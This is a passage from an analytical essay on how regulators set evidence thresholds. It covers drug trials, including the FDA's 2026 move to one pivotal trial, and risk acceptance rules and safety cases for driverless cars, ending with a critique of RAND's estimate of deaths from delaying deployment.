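Changing the inputs in Montazerhodjat and Lo's formulas gives the following for pancreatic cancer. The first two rows report their own limits.

| Change | Best limit | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Prior of 60% instead of 50% | 51.2% | about 690 |
| Prior of 20% | 7% | about 1,570 |
| Waiting costs half as much | 14% | about 1,550 |
| Side effects are twice as bad | 13% | about 1,360 |
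| A working drug relieves a tenth of the burden | 3.6% | about 1,670 |
| Prior of 20%, and a tenth of the burden | 1.9% | about 1,430 |

Montazerhodjat and Lo use a 50 percent prior that the drug works because it is neutral, and they accept that the FDA, which sees every company's data, could choose a better one. At 60 percent, their figures imply that approving the drug with no trial would do less expected harm than running the trial in the second row. Even at 50 percent, the trial beats approval without a trial by only about 12 percent, partly because the model gives a trial no value beyond the one decision it informs.

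Almost all the harm from waiting falls on patients outside the trial. Counting these patients improves on the usual approach, which ignores them, but γ is an assumed number, and halving it halves the limit.

The figure for c₂ is harder to defend. Montazerhodjat and Lo count the whole burden of the disease as the harm of rejecting a working drug, as if the drug would have cured everyone, although the trial is designed around a benefit of an eighth of a standard deviation. Few cancer drugs come close to a cure. If a working drug would relieve a tenth of the burden, the case for a looser limit nearly disappears. Their assumption that every useless drug has side effects, which they call a worst case, introduces some error in the other direction.

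A looser limit would also change which drugs companies test. Suppose a trial costs $100 million and a company suspects that its drug does nothing. With a 2.5 percent limit, the trial is a profitable bet only if approval would be worth more than $4 billion, but with a 27.9 percent limit, that figure drops to $360 million. More weak drugs would enter trials and the prior would fall, so a limit chosen for a 50 percent prior would soon be too loose. A regulator could discourage this by making approval expire unless later data confirm the benefit, but getting those data can take years, as it did with Makena.

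Someone also has to decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest an advisory board of patient representatives, perhaps with doctors and company executives. FDA officials would still make the final decision so that no group could manipulate it. A board would helpfully make the weighting public, but a range from 2 to 51 percent leaves plenty of room for lobbying over the inputs. Other things being equal, the calculation supports looser limits for deadlier diseases, but it does not justify 27.9 percent or any other specific figure for pancreatic cancer.

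### Asking patients for the costs

Later work replaces the burden-of-disease figures with patients' own choices. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey in which people with heart failure chose between hypothetical devices with different benefits and risks. Researchers could estimate from the answers how much added risk of death or complications a patient would accept for another year of life.

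Chaudhuri and colleagues then considered a device that, if it works, gives one more year of life with marked limits on physical activity. It also adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of dying within 30 days and 10 points to the risk of complications. By the patients' valuation, approving a useless device was 3.5 times as bad as rejecting a working one. With 600 patients per arm and a 50 percent prior, the best limit was 3.2 percent, close to the convention. It ranged from 4.5 percent with no added risk of death to 2.0 percent with an added risk of one percentage point.

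The best limit varied much more between patients than the average differed from 2.5 percent. It was 9.4 percent for a risk-tolerant group, which included more people who already had a heart device. A risk-averse group would not have wanted the device even if it worked, so the best decision for them was to reject it without a trial. An average of the two would suit neither group. Cautious patients can decline an approved treatment, so there is a case for setting the limit nearer to what the risk-tolerant group wants, provided that doctors explain how weak the evidence is.

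This approach avoids one fault of the earlier model, which counted the whole burden of the disease as the loss from a rejection. The loss is now the value of the extra year minus the risks. The result is still sensitive to the assumed benefit, and reducing that benefit from one year to 0.8 of a year lowers the limit to 0.4 percent. Six device makers and the FDA funded the work, and several of its authors worked for them.

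### One pivotal trial by default

In February 2026 the FDA made a much larger change to its threshold without any such calculation. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that the agency would normally require one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two trials. Makary was the FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its center for vaccines and other biological products. Since 1997, Congress had allowed approval based on one trial.

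If each trial limits a useless drug's chance of passing to 2.5 percent, requiring two independent trials lets through 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.0625 percent, of useless drugs. Requiring only one lets through 40 times as many, but it also rejects fewer working drugs, because a working drug has to succeed only once. If each trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time, requiring one trial rejects 10 percent of working drugs and requiring two rejects 19 percent. These figures don't include the confirmatory evidence.

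| | Two trials | One trial |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs that pass | 0.0625% | 2.5% |
| Working drugs that fail | 19% | 10% |
| Useless share of approved drugs, if half of those tested work | 0.08% | 2.7% |
| Useless share of approved drugs, if a tenth of those tested work | 0.7% | 20% |

Prasad and Makary in effect mainly argue that the prior probability that a drug works has risen. They write that two trials made sense when companies tested substances whose action nobody understood. Scientists can now often show how a drug works before the trial and measure its effects on the body during it. They add that a second trial is no protection if both are badly designed, and that reviewers could examine one trial more closely. Dropping one pivotal trial, which costs $30 million to $150 million, would bring drugs to market sooner and more cheaply. They would still ask for two trials when a drug's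 mechanism is unclear or the trial measures only a surrogate endpoint.

The table supports Prasad and Makary if most drugs that reach a pivotal trial work, and counts against them if few do. A plausible mechanism is also weaker evidence than they suggest, as the deaths from encainide and flecainide showed. Confirmatory evidence would have to screen out 39 of every 40 useless drugs that pass the trial to bring their pass rate back to its old level, and Prasad and Makary don't estimate how many it screens out.

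Former officials objected more to how the change was made than to the use of single trials. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked who had been consulted and what data supported a policy announced in a short journal article. Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the FDA's drug center until he left in 2025, said the shift and its announcement were among his reasons for leaving. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, thought the scientific factors were reasonable but wanted far more detail. He noted that over half of approvals already rested on one trial with supporting evidence, and that many of the heart trials he had worked on were large enough to meet the two-trial standard on their own.

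Finally, Califf distinguishes the number of trials from the strictness of the test. A company could combine the patients from two trials into one and apply a 0.0625 percent limit. The same share of useless drugs would pass, but only about 9 percent of working drugs would fail instead of 19 percent. However, the company would lose protection against a fault peculiar to one trial, such as an unusual group of patients or a careless investigator, which adding patients cannot correct.

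On June 24, 2026, the FDA put the policy into a revised draft of its guidance to companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*. Under the draft, a company relying on one trial will generally need either a "highly persuasive" trial or "strong" confirmatory evidence. The comment period closed on September 22. By early December the guidance was still a nonbinding draft, and both Prasad and Makary had left office. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reports that leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued in September against making one trial a "rigid, default position". The European agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but only with statistical evidence considerably stronger than usual.

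The FDA's revised draft guidance also comes close to Montazerhodjat and Lo's proposal. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the agency may accept a limit above 2.5 percent when a disease is severe, rare or lacks good treatments, if the company justifies the figure and the agency agrees to it in advance. The stated reason is that uncertainty about a drug has to be weighed against the risk of rejecting or delaying one that works. The FDA has long made such allowances case by case, but UCLA Anderson Review notes that the agency has trouble defending its decisions when the rules seem to change from drug to drug. The draft lists the considerations but gives no formula for combining them.

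In January 2026 the FDA had also issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods in drug trials. A Bayesian analysis starts from a stated prior and updates it with the results to give a probability that the drug works. Prasad and Makary see it as a way to include evidence that a count of trials leaves out. A generous prior can make a weak drug meet the criterion for success, so under the June draft, companies are to agree on both the prior and the criterion with the agency when they design the trial. The analysis supplies only the probability, and the level required for approval still depends on how harmful each of the two errors would be.

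### What carries over to machines

As with drugs, any deployment threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A program that renews prescriptions should not have to meet the same standard of proof as one that schedules appointments, and a regulator can write down the harm of mistakenly releasing each one and of mistakenly withholding it. The term for waiting also applies, because delaying a safer car for more testing mostly harms people who are not in the test.

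The trial itself is harder to transfer to autonomous systems. A drug company can randomly assign patients to its drug or a placebo, then sell the same pill it tested. A robotaxi company compares its crashes with those of people who drove other cars on other trips, and it may replace the software before the comparison is finished. A flaw in that software can also affect every car in the fleet at once. The argument from patients' choice does not apply to pedestrians, who cannot decline exposure to an approved car.

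## Rules for acceptable risk and what a safety case must show

Engineers who build railways, power stations and factories have rarely worked out a threshold from the harm of each error, the way Montazerhodjat and Lo did for drugs. They use general rules about how much risk is acceptable, and developers of driverless cars have borrowed several of them. On American roads, the most lenient of these rules would allow a driverless fleet to kill about 39,000 people a year, and the strictest about 340.

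Both figures come from the same example, in which driverless cars take over all driving in the US. In 2024, 39,254 people died on US roads, or about 1.15 for every 10,000 residents. Each rule implies a limit on how many people the driverless cars could kill in a year.

### Risks people choose and risks others impose

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to infer acceptable risk from behavior, an approach economists call revealed preference. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as flying, hunting and using electric power with the value of their benefits. He assumed that society had reached a tolerable balance by trial and error, so existing risks show what people are willing to accept. Starr found that people accepted about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose as from those imposed on them.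 The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Driverless cars put pedestrians at a risk that only the passengers have chosen. About 7,000 pedestrians die on US roads each year, and so do about 32,000 other people, most of them in or on a motor vehicle. If the present risk is acceptable for people who ride, Starr's ratio of a thousand to one would allow about 32 pedestrian deaths a year. But Americans already tolerate 7,000, which Starr's method would also count as acceptable, so its two answers differ by a factor of about 200. His ratio is an average over very different activities, and a regulator can't use it as a limit for any one of them.

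People may also put up with a risk without finding it acceptable. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly about 30 activities and technologies, and respondents thought many should be safer than they were. The distinction between chosen and imposed risk is the part of Starr's work that survives.

### Fixed limits from factories and railways

British safety law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. An employer must take a precaution unless the sacrifice involved, in "money, time or trouble", is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

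Suppose that a better sensor would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so the benefit is worth $13 billion a year. Under the British rule, a safety measure is required unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and regulators have read "grossly" as a factor of between 2 and 10. With a factor of 3, carmakers would have to fit the sensor unless it cost more than $39 billion a year, or about $135 for each of the 290 million vehicles in the US.

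ALARP applies between two limits, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The HSE normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public. It calls a risk below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable" and usually asks for no further reduction. The risk of death from human driving in the United States is already above the upper limit. A driverless fleet would have to cut deaths by 13 percent before a regulator using these limits could consider it, and by more than 99 percent before the regulator stopped asking for improvements.

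The executive developed these limits for hazardous workplaces such as nuclear plants, where only a few people live close enough to face the highest risk. If everyone in a country of 340 million faced an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000, about 34,000 people would die each year.

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a rule from German railway engineering, starts from the age at which people are least likely to die. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts the risk of death from technical causes for children aged 5 to 15 at 2 in 10,000 a year. It assumes that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems, so no single system may add more than

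0.0002 / 20 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000 a year. For the American fleet, that is 3,400 deaths. Deaths at that age have since become rarer, and at today's rates in rich countries the limit would be about half as high or lower.

MEM limits the risk that a new system adds to a person's life. A railway engineer can reasonably ignore whatever the railway replaces, but most of a driverless fleet's effect on risk comes from replacing human drivers. A fleet that caused 4,000 deaths a year would fail the test, although it would prevent 35,000. If the analyst subtracted the human-driver crashes it prevents, the fleet would add no risk on average, and MEM would not constrain it at all.

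### Comparisons with what is already there

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as a comparable existing one. The new system can be worse in one respect if it makes up for this elsewhere. The driverless fleet, with 39,254 deaths, passes when compared with human drivers.

GAMAB becomes much stricter if the comparable system is another driverless fleet. If one company's cars reach a rate equivalent to 10,000 deaths a year, a competitor at 15,000 would fail, even in a city where the first company does not operate and the competitor's cars would replace human drivers.

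Positive risk balance requires a system to cause less harm overall than the human activity it replaces. A German government ethics commission adopted it for automated driving in 2017. Any real improvement satisfies the rule, but the choice of baseline again matters. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines the rule by comparison with a "state of the art" human-driven vehicle. A new car with automatic emergency braking is safer than the average car on the road, so under that definition a fleet would have to do better than 39,254 deaths by some margin.

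Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The draft statement, published in June in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard at the lowest level the Act allows.

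Some respondents to an earlier consultation had wanted a higher standard. The department replied that nobody had defined one and that it would add to the requirements in international rules. The department also said a higher standard would delay the cars and their safety benefits, so it openly counted the harm of withholding them when it chose a threshold.

A careful and competent driver is not drunk, distracted or breaking traffic rules, but the draft gives no figure for how often such a driver crashes. In the United States, about 30 percent of road deaths involve a drunk driver and about 8 percent involve distraction. If those categories did not overlap, removing them would leave about 24,000 deaths. This estimate is rough, partly because careful people also avoid crashes caused by speeding and fatigue.

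The department considered requiring a set percentage fewer collisions but decided against it. British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results for some time, and collision figures are available only after the decision to authorize. Officials will therefore judge behavior, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, against ten principles. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That doesn't follow, because a car can pass every test of ordinary driving and still misread a rare scene, and so can every other car that runs its software. The government's annual review of the fleet's performance would have to catch such faults after release.

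The consultation closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The statement was still a draft in late November. Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026) reported then that the motor trade's professional body had complained that the draft sets no standard for the mechanics who repair and recalibrate the cars. In Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2025), a minister says the target for implementing the whole Act is the second half of 2027.

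EU rules from 2022 also use human driving as a baseline, but they give a sample figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. American vehicles spend about 109 billion hours a year on the road, assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour, so under the EU figure the fleet could cause about 11,000 deaths a year.

| Rule | Most deaths a year | Cut from 39,254 | Implied error weight |
|---|---|---|---|
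| GAMAB, against human drivers | 39,254 | None | 1 |
| Positive risk balance | Just under 39,254 | Any | Just above 1 |
| ALARP, upper limit | 34,000 | 13% | 1.15 |
| Careful and competent driver (rough) | 24,000 | 38% | 1.6 |
| EU sample figure | 11,000 | 72% | 3.6 |
| MEM | 3,400 | 91% | 11.5 |
| ALARP, "broadly acceptable" | 340 | 99% | 115 |

The last column divides the present number of deaths by the limit, which gives the value of w at which the rule for known rates, m < h/w, would produce the same limit. A regulator who applied MEM to American cars would be counting one death caused by a machine as equal to 11.5 caused by people, although the engineers who wrote the rule never considered that comparison.

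The implied weights also vary by country. About 1,600 people a year die on Great Britain's roads, or roughly 2.4 per 100,000. MEM would imply a weight of 2.4 there, and the upper ALARP limit would allow driverless cars to kill four times as many people as human drivers do. Fixed limits can therefore be too lenient as well as too strict, which is a good reason to prefer a comparison with human performance whenever a machine takes over a task people already do.

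### What an average can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that being safer on average is not enough, partly because a fleet could reduce total deaths while moving risk onto pedestrians. Suppose driverless cars doubled the 7,000 annual pedestrian deaths but halved the 32,000 other road deaths. The total would fall from about 39,000 to 30,000, which would satisfy GAMAB, positive risk balance and the upper ALARP limit, even though 7,000 more pedestrians would die each year.

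Koopman is also concerned about negligence. He and the law professor William Widen argue that a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver. Someone who runs a red light and kills a cyclist cannot escape blame by citing 30 years without a crash, and on this view a company should not escape it by citing its fleet's average safety record. They would also treat a pattern of negligent driving as a defect that the company must fix, even if the fleet is safer overall than human drivers.

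Existing rules give regulators little help with this. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examines the EU rules and an earlier UN regulation and finds it unclear how a developer should address anything beyond net accident statistics.

Those who favor judging a fleet by its average risk can reply that a ban on any increase in risk for any group would also cause deaths. Suppose a fleet halves the 32,000 deaths but raises pedestrian deaths by 1 percent. It would prevent about 16,000 deaths, but 70 more pedestrians would be killed. Blocking that fleet would mean giving each additional pedestrian death more than 200 times the weight of each death prevented. Courts can convict a driver without banning driving, and they can likewise make a company pay for negligence in a red-light crash without taking its fleet off the road.

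The reply shows that an absolute ban on shifting risk is wrong, but it doesn't justify judging safety by the average alone. In the example with 7,000 extra deaths, pedestrians bear a large new risk so that other people can be safer, and compensation can't bring back those who die. A regulator can require separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists and state how large an increase in risk it will accept. Britain has taken this approach in its draft principles, under which developers should avoid any "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group of road users, but the principles don't define "disproportionate".

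Separate figures for each group also require more evidence. Pedestrians account for fewer than one in five road deaths, so a fleet must drive five to six times as far to reach a given number of expected pedestrian deaths as to reach the same number of expected deaths of all kinds. If analysts test 20 groups separately at the usual 5 percent level, they should expect about one to look worse by chance.

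### How engineers build a safety case

A regulator cannot tell from any of these rules whether a particular fleet meets its limit. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) holds that "safe enough" is "not just a number, it is an argument", and the developer sets out that argument in a safety case.

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "these cars are acceptably safe to carry passengers without a driver in this city, at up to 45 miles an hour, except in snow." The stated conditions are the operational design domain, and the claim covers nothing outside them. The developer divides the top claim into sub-claims that together would make it true, and keeps dividing those until evidence can support each one. Reviewers then look for defeaters, reasons a claim might be false or its support might fail.

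| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| When a part fails, the car stops safely | Engineers disable sensors and computers on a test track | The main sensor and its backup share a power supply |
| The car avoids crashes as well as an attentive human | Simulated near-collisions, compared with a model of such a driver | Simulated pedestrians behave more predictably than real ones |
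| Remote staff can help cars that are stuck | Staffing records and timed drills | A blackout strands more cars than the staff can handle |
| The company will notice new problems after release | Crash reports and sensor logs | The cars do not register light contact with cyclists |

John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute distinguish defeaters that contradict a claim, defeaters that cast doubt on the evidence, and defeaters that leave the evidence intact but break its link to the claim. The shared power supply contradicts a claim, because one fault could disable both sensors. The simulated pedestrians break the link between evidence and claim, because the simulation may have run exactly as the engineers intended and still reveal little about real streets.

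A developer can answer a defeater with more evidence, a change to the car or a narrower claim. If nobody has tested the car after dark, for example, the developer can restrict it to daylight. Any doubt that remains belongs in the safety case as part of the residual risk.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's approach, in which the top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo sorts hazards into architectural hazards, which come from the vehicle's hardware and software, behavioral hazards, which come from how it drives, and operational hazards, which come from running the service. Reviewers assess the quality of the evidence and whether the argument built on it holds. They consider individual events as well as totals, so a crash rate well below that of human drivers, which Waymo reports, does not excuse a dangerous maneuver. This partly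 answers Koopman's objection. The paper explains the method but does not contain the full evidence for any particular release.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for the safety of autonomous products, first appeared in 2020 with Koopman as its main author. It lists subjects that a safety case must cover, from sensor faults to maintenance and the behavior of people nearby, and it calls for an independent assessment. It sets no crash rate or number of test miles, so the developer has to choose and defend a limit.

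The standard also uses safety performance indicators to check the safety case against what happens on the road. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold tied to a particular claim. A company might claim that its cars pass too close to a cyclist no more than once in 10,000 encounters. If the logs show three such passes in 10,000 encounters, the claim is probably false and the company has to revise its case, even if nobody has been hurt. A regulator can therefore act long before there are enough deaths to compare fatality rates.

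### What "unreasonable risk" leaves out

"Absence of unreasonable risk" can't be tested until someone sets a limit. *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains that risk acceptance criteria define the phrase, and that a system counts as safe if its residual risk is below the level they set. A company could therefore make the same top-level claim in its safety case for a fleet that kills 3,400 people a year, judged by MEM, and for one that kills 39,254, judged by GAMAB.

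Whatever the limit, the claim usually covers only the risk from the machine and leaves out the harm of withholding it. A fleet that is never deployed poses no unreasonable risk. Using the human baseline as the limit helps only a little. A fleet that would cause 20,000 deaths a year and one that would cause 5,000 both pass, and the safety case does not show that delaying the safer fleet by a year causes 15,000 more deaths than delaying the other.

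Developers and regulators could include that harm in at least two ways, leaving aside whether they should. Regulators can consider it when they choose the standard, as the British government did, and then leave it out of individual cases. A developer can add a separate claim that releasing the car now would do less harm than testing it for another year first, and support it with evidence on how people in the area travel now and how much the extra year would improve the car.

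The ALARP argument can also introduce an error weight, since "time" is one of the sacrifices that count against a precaution. Suppose that a fleet would cause 24,000 deaths a year, and that each year of delay would lead to about 15,000 additional deaths. Fitting a sensor that prevents 1,000 deaths a year would delay the fleet by one year, the cars will last for ten, and nobody can add the sensor later. The delay would then cause 15,000 deaths to prevent 10,000. On a plain count, the company should release the cars without the sensor. With a disproportion factor of 3, however, it would have to wait, because 15,000 is only one and a half times 10,000. A factor meant to make companies spend more money on safety would then act as an error weight of 3.

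The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Article 9(5) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, is "judged to be acceptable". Because the provider must judge each hazard separately, a system with one unacceptable hazard fails even if it reduces harm overall. The article also requires providers to reduce risks by design as far as "technically feasible", which appears stricter than ALARP because it does not mention cost. Many medical devices count as high-risk systems under the Act, while cars come mainly under separate vehicle law.

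*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, October 2026) points out that the Act does not fully settle what makes a risk acceptable. The paper considers robots that keep learning after release and will therefore sometimes act against human values, however well their makers train them. It proposes that the remaining risk is acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment. Limits must reflect how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm is reversible, so a frequent small failure may be tolerable when a rare catastrophe is not. Justification depends on who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it and whether victims can obtain redress.

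These conditions directly address the shifting of risk onto pedestrians, which a single death rate does not show. But van Lier and colleagues give no numbers, and they list "non-deployment" among the responses when a developer cannot credibly limit the risk. That treats withholding a system as the safe choice, which may be true of a household robot that does chores people could do themselves, but isn't true of a car that would replace drunk drivers.

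### Where the law requires a safety case

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It adopted two regulations because European authorities approve vehicles before sale, while American manufacturers certify their own. GlobalAutoRegs lists the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale as UN Regulation 185, which the British government expected to take effect in early 2027.

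Under the rules, manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also keep monitoring the cars after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity" and notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. National authorities will therefore have to decide how much evidence is enough, and two authorities could reach opposite conclusions about the same car.

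The United States voted for the rules, but they have no legal force there until the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, writes its own. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) calls that process "lengthy and uncertain". In the same week, NHTSA withdrew a Biden-era proposal for a voluntary program to oversee driverless cars. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that by July the administration was developing requirements for how the cars behave on the road.

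Two bills in Congress would require safety cases. One of them, the SELF DRIVE Act, covers vehicles in general, and a House subcommittee approved it by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Manufacturers would have to make their safety cases available to regulators, but under the January draft they could certify the cases themselves, as Smart Cities Dive reported. In testimony for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026) objected that the draft would allow companies to sell driverless cars without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". The objection is persuasive because a company has little incentive to search for reasons its own argument might fail.

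The other bill covers trucks and had much wider support. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that a driverless truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one. That requirement is close to GAMAB, and the department would still have to decide whether to compare driverless trucks with the average truck driver or a careful one.

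## RAND's estimate of the lives lost by waiting for safer cars

If a safety case leaves out the harm of withholding a car, someone has to estimate that harm separately. The best-known estimate for driverless cars is in *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), from the nonprofit research institute RAND. Kalra and Groves compared releasing the cars when they are 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average human driver. They concluded that waiting for the higher levels could lead to more than half a million additional American deaths. Their arithmetic holds up well. The weak point is their assumption that the cars would improve slowly until companies deployed them widely and then spread quickly, which is roughly the opposite of what has happened so far.

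### What the model calculates

For each year, the user of the model enters the miles Americans drive (V), the share of those miles in driverless cars (s), and the deaths per mile with human drivers (h) and with driverless cars (m). In simplified form, road deaths that year are

V[(1 − s)h + sm].

Subtracting this from the deaths in a future without driverless cars gives the lives saved. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that every input can change over time. Human driving may become safer, driverless cars may lead people to travel more, and cars already on the road may or may not receive later improvements. The model only calculates the consequences of what the user enters and does not predict any of these changes.

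Kalra and Groves compared the three policies across about 500 possible futures. Over 15 years, the 10 percent policy saved more lives than the two stricter ones in nearly all of these futures, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). Over 30 years, it saved more lives in every future, often by more than half a million. The policies saved nearly the same number of lives only when cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

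Kalra's husband had worked on Google's driverless car project and ran a company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the research. Readers can also check the main result themselves, because it needs very little data.

### Why an early start wins

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average driver. The cars are 90 percent safer by 2035 and account for 80 percent of all miles after 40 years. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are 90 percent safer, and the cars take only 30 years to reach the same share of miles. By 2070, the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000.

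A simple hand calculation gives almost the same ratio. Suppose human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year, and adoption and safety both rise in a straight line between RAND's dates. In 2030 the early cars drive 20 percent of all miles and are about 63 percent safer, so they save 40,000 × 0.20 × 0.63, or about 5,000 lives.

| Year | Saved that year, early release | Saved that year, waiting until 2040 | Total lives lost so far by waiting |
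|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5,000 | 0 | 18,000 |
| 2035 | 10,800 | 0 | 57,000 |
| 2050 | 21,600 | 9,600 | 252,000 |
| 2070 | 28,800 | 28,800 | 408,000 |

Over the 50 years, early release saves 840,000 lives and waiting saves 432,000. RAND's totals are higher because its researchers assumed that travel would grow. A 75 percent policy saves about 540,000 lives if the cars reach that level in 2036.

Early release saves few lives at first, because the cars are few and only slightly safer than human drivers. Most of the difference in deaths appears decades later, when a country that began replacing its cars in 2020 is well ahead of one that began in 2040. CEI made the same point about drugs, arguing that late approval delays every later stage of use.

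### Which assumptions matter

Changing one assumption at a time in the small version gives these totals for 2020 to 2070.

| Change | Saved by early release | Saved by waiting | Lives lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 840,000 | 432,000 | 408,000 |
| Deployment does not speed improvement, so early cars also take until 2040 to become 90% safer | 821,000 | 432,000 | 389,000 |
| Early cars at first kill 50% more people per mile than human drivers | 822,000 | 432,000 | 390,000 |
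| Early cars never get beyond 10% safer | 96,000 | 432,000 | −336,000 |
| Testing alone makes cars 90% safer by 2025, and the strict policy releases them then | 861,000 | 864,000 | −3,000 |

Groves argued in RAND's press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), that developers could use early deployment to improve their cars faster. The second row removes that benefit, and the early cars save just 19,000 fewer lives. The claim matters much more for how long the wait lasts. If cars need wide deployment to become very safe, a strict regulator may wait 20 years for them, but if testing is enough, the wait is short and almost no lives are lost.

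Kalra and Groves varied the speed of improvement and the pace of adoption. Their worked example assumes that people would adopt the safer cars faster, which favors waiting. Slow adoption alone is unlikely to make waiting save more lives, since the early cars would have to take about 80 years instead of 40 to reach 80 percent of miles driven.

They discussed two other problems but left them out of the comparison. A fleet released as 10 percent safer may not be, and there could be a public backlash. Kalra said that a crash by even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life of all. She therefore thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, a more cautious position than the one her study is usually cited for.

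### Objections to releasing cars at 10 percent

Nobody knew in 2017 how to tell that a car was 10 percent safer. RAND's *When Will We Know Self-Driving Cars Are Safe?* (2016) had already pointed out that no road test could cover enough conditions, and proving safety by driving would have taken decades. A blog post, *Rand's AV Study* (2017), objected that the policy needs someone who can recognize the break-even point and be believed. Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, add a reason a developer might misjudge that point. Driverless cars should eliminate crashes caused by drunk or distracted drivers, but they may do no better in crashes for which no driver is directly responsible.

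The best reply is in the third row of the table. Cars that start out killing 50 percent more people than human drivers would cause about 1,900 additional deaths before becoming safer than them in 2025, but by 2070 they would still have saved far more lives than waiting. However, this reply would also justify releasing cars that everyone knows are worse than human drivers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised that possibility, and the 10 percent policy rules it out. The 1,900 deaths would be certain and soon, while the lives saved depend on a forecast of several decades of improvement. A small first fleet is a better answer, since a regulator can withdraw it before a mistake kills many people.

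That commentary also warned that manufacturers might make cars only as safe as the rules require. This is the most serious objection, because a fleet that stays only 10 percent safer than human drivers saves less than a quarter as many lives as waiting would. Early release saves more lives than waiting only if the cars eventually become at least 46 percent safer than human drivers. A regulator can address this by announcing at the start that the required safety level will rise. Liability and competition also give companies reasons to exceed the minimum.

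*How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that a software update can introduce a major safety problem into a fleet that had achieved a positive risk balance. A company can withdraw a bad update as quickly as it can send one, but only if it notices the problem.

A 2026 proposal is meant to let developers keep learning without an early mass release. Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by people whose relatives were killed or seriously hurt in crashes, wants driverless cars to be ten times safer than human drivers before full commercial deployment. That is a 90 percent reduction in risk, the same as in RAND's strictest policy. Cars two or four times safer could operate in supervised pilots. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), whose author contributed to the proposal, presents these pilots as the answer to RAND because they save some lives and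 give developers practice.

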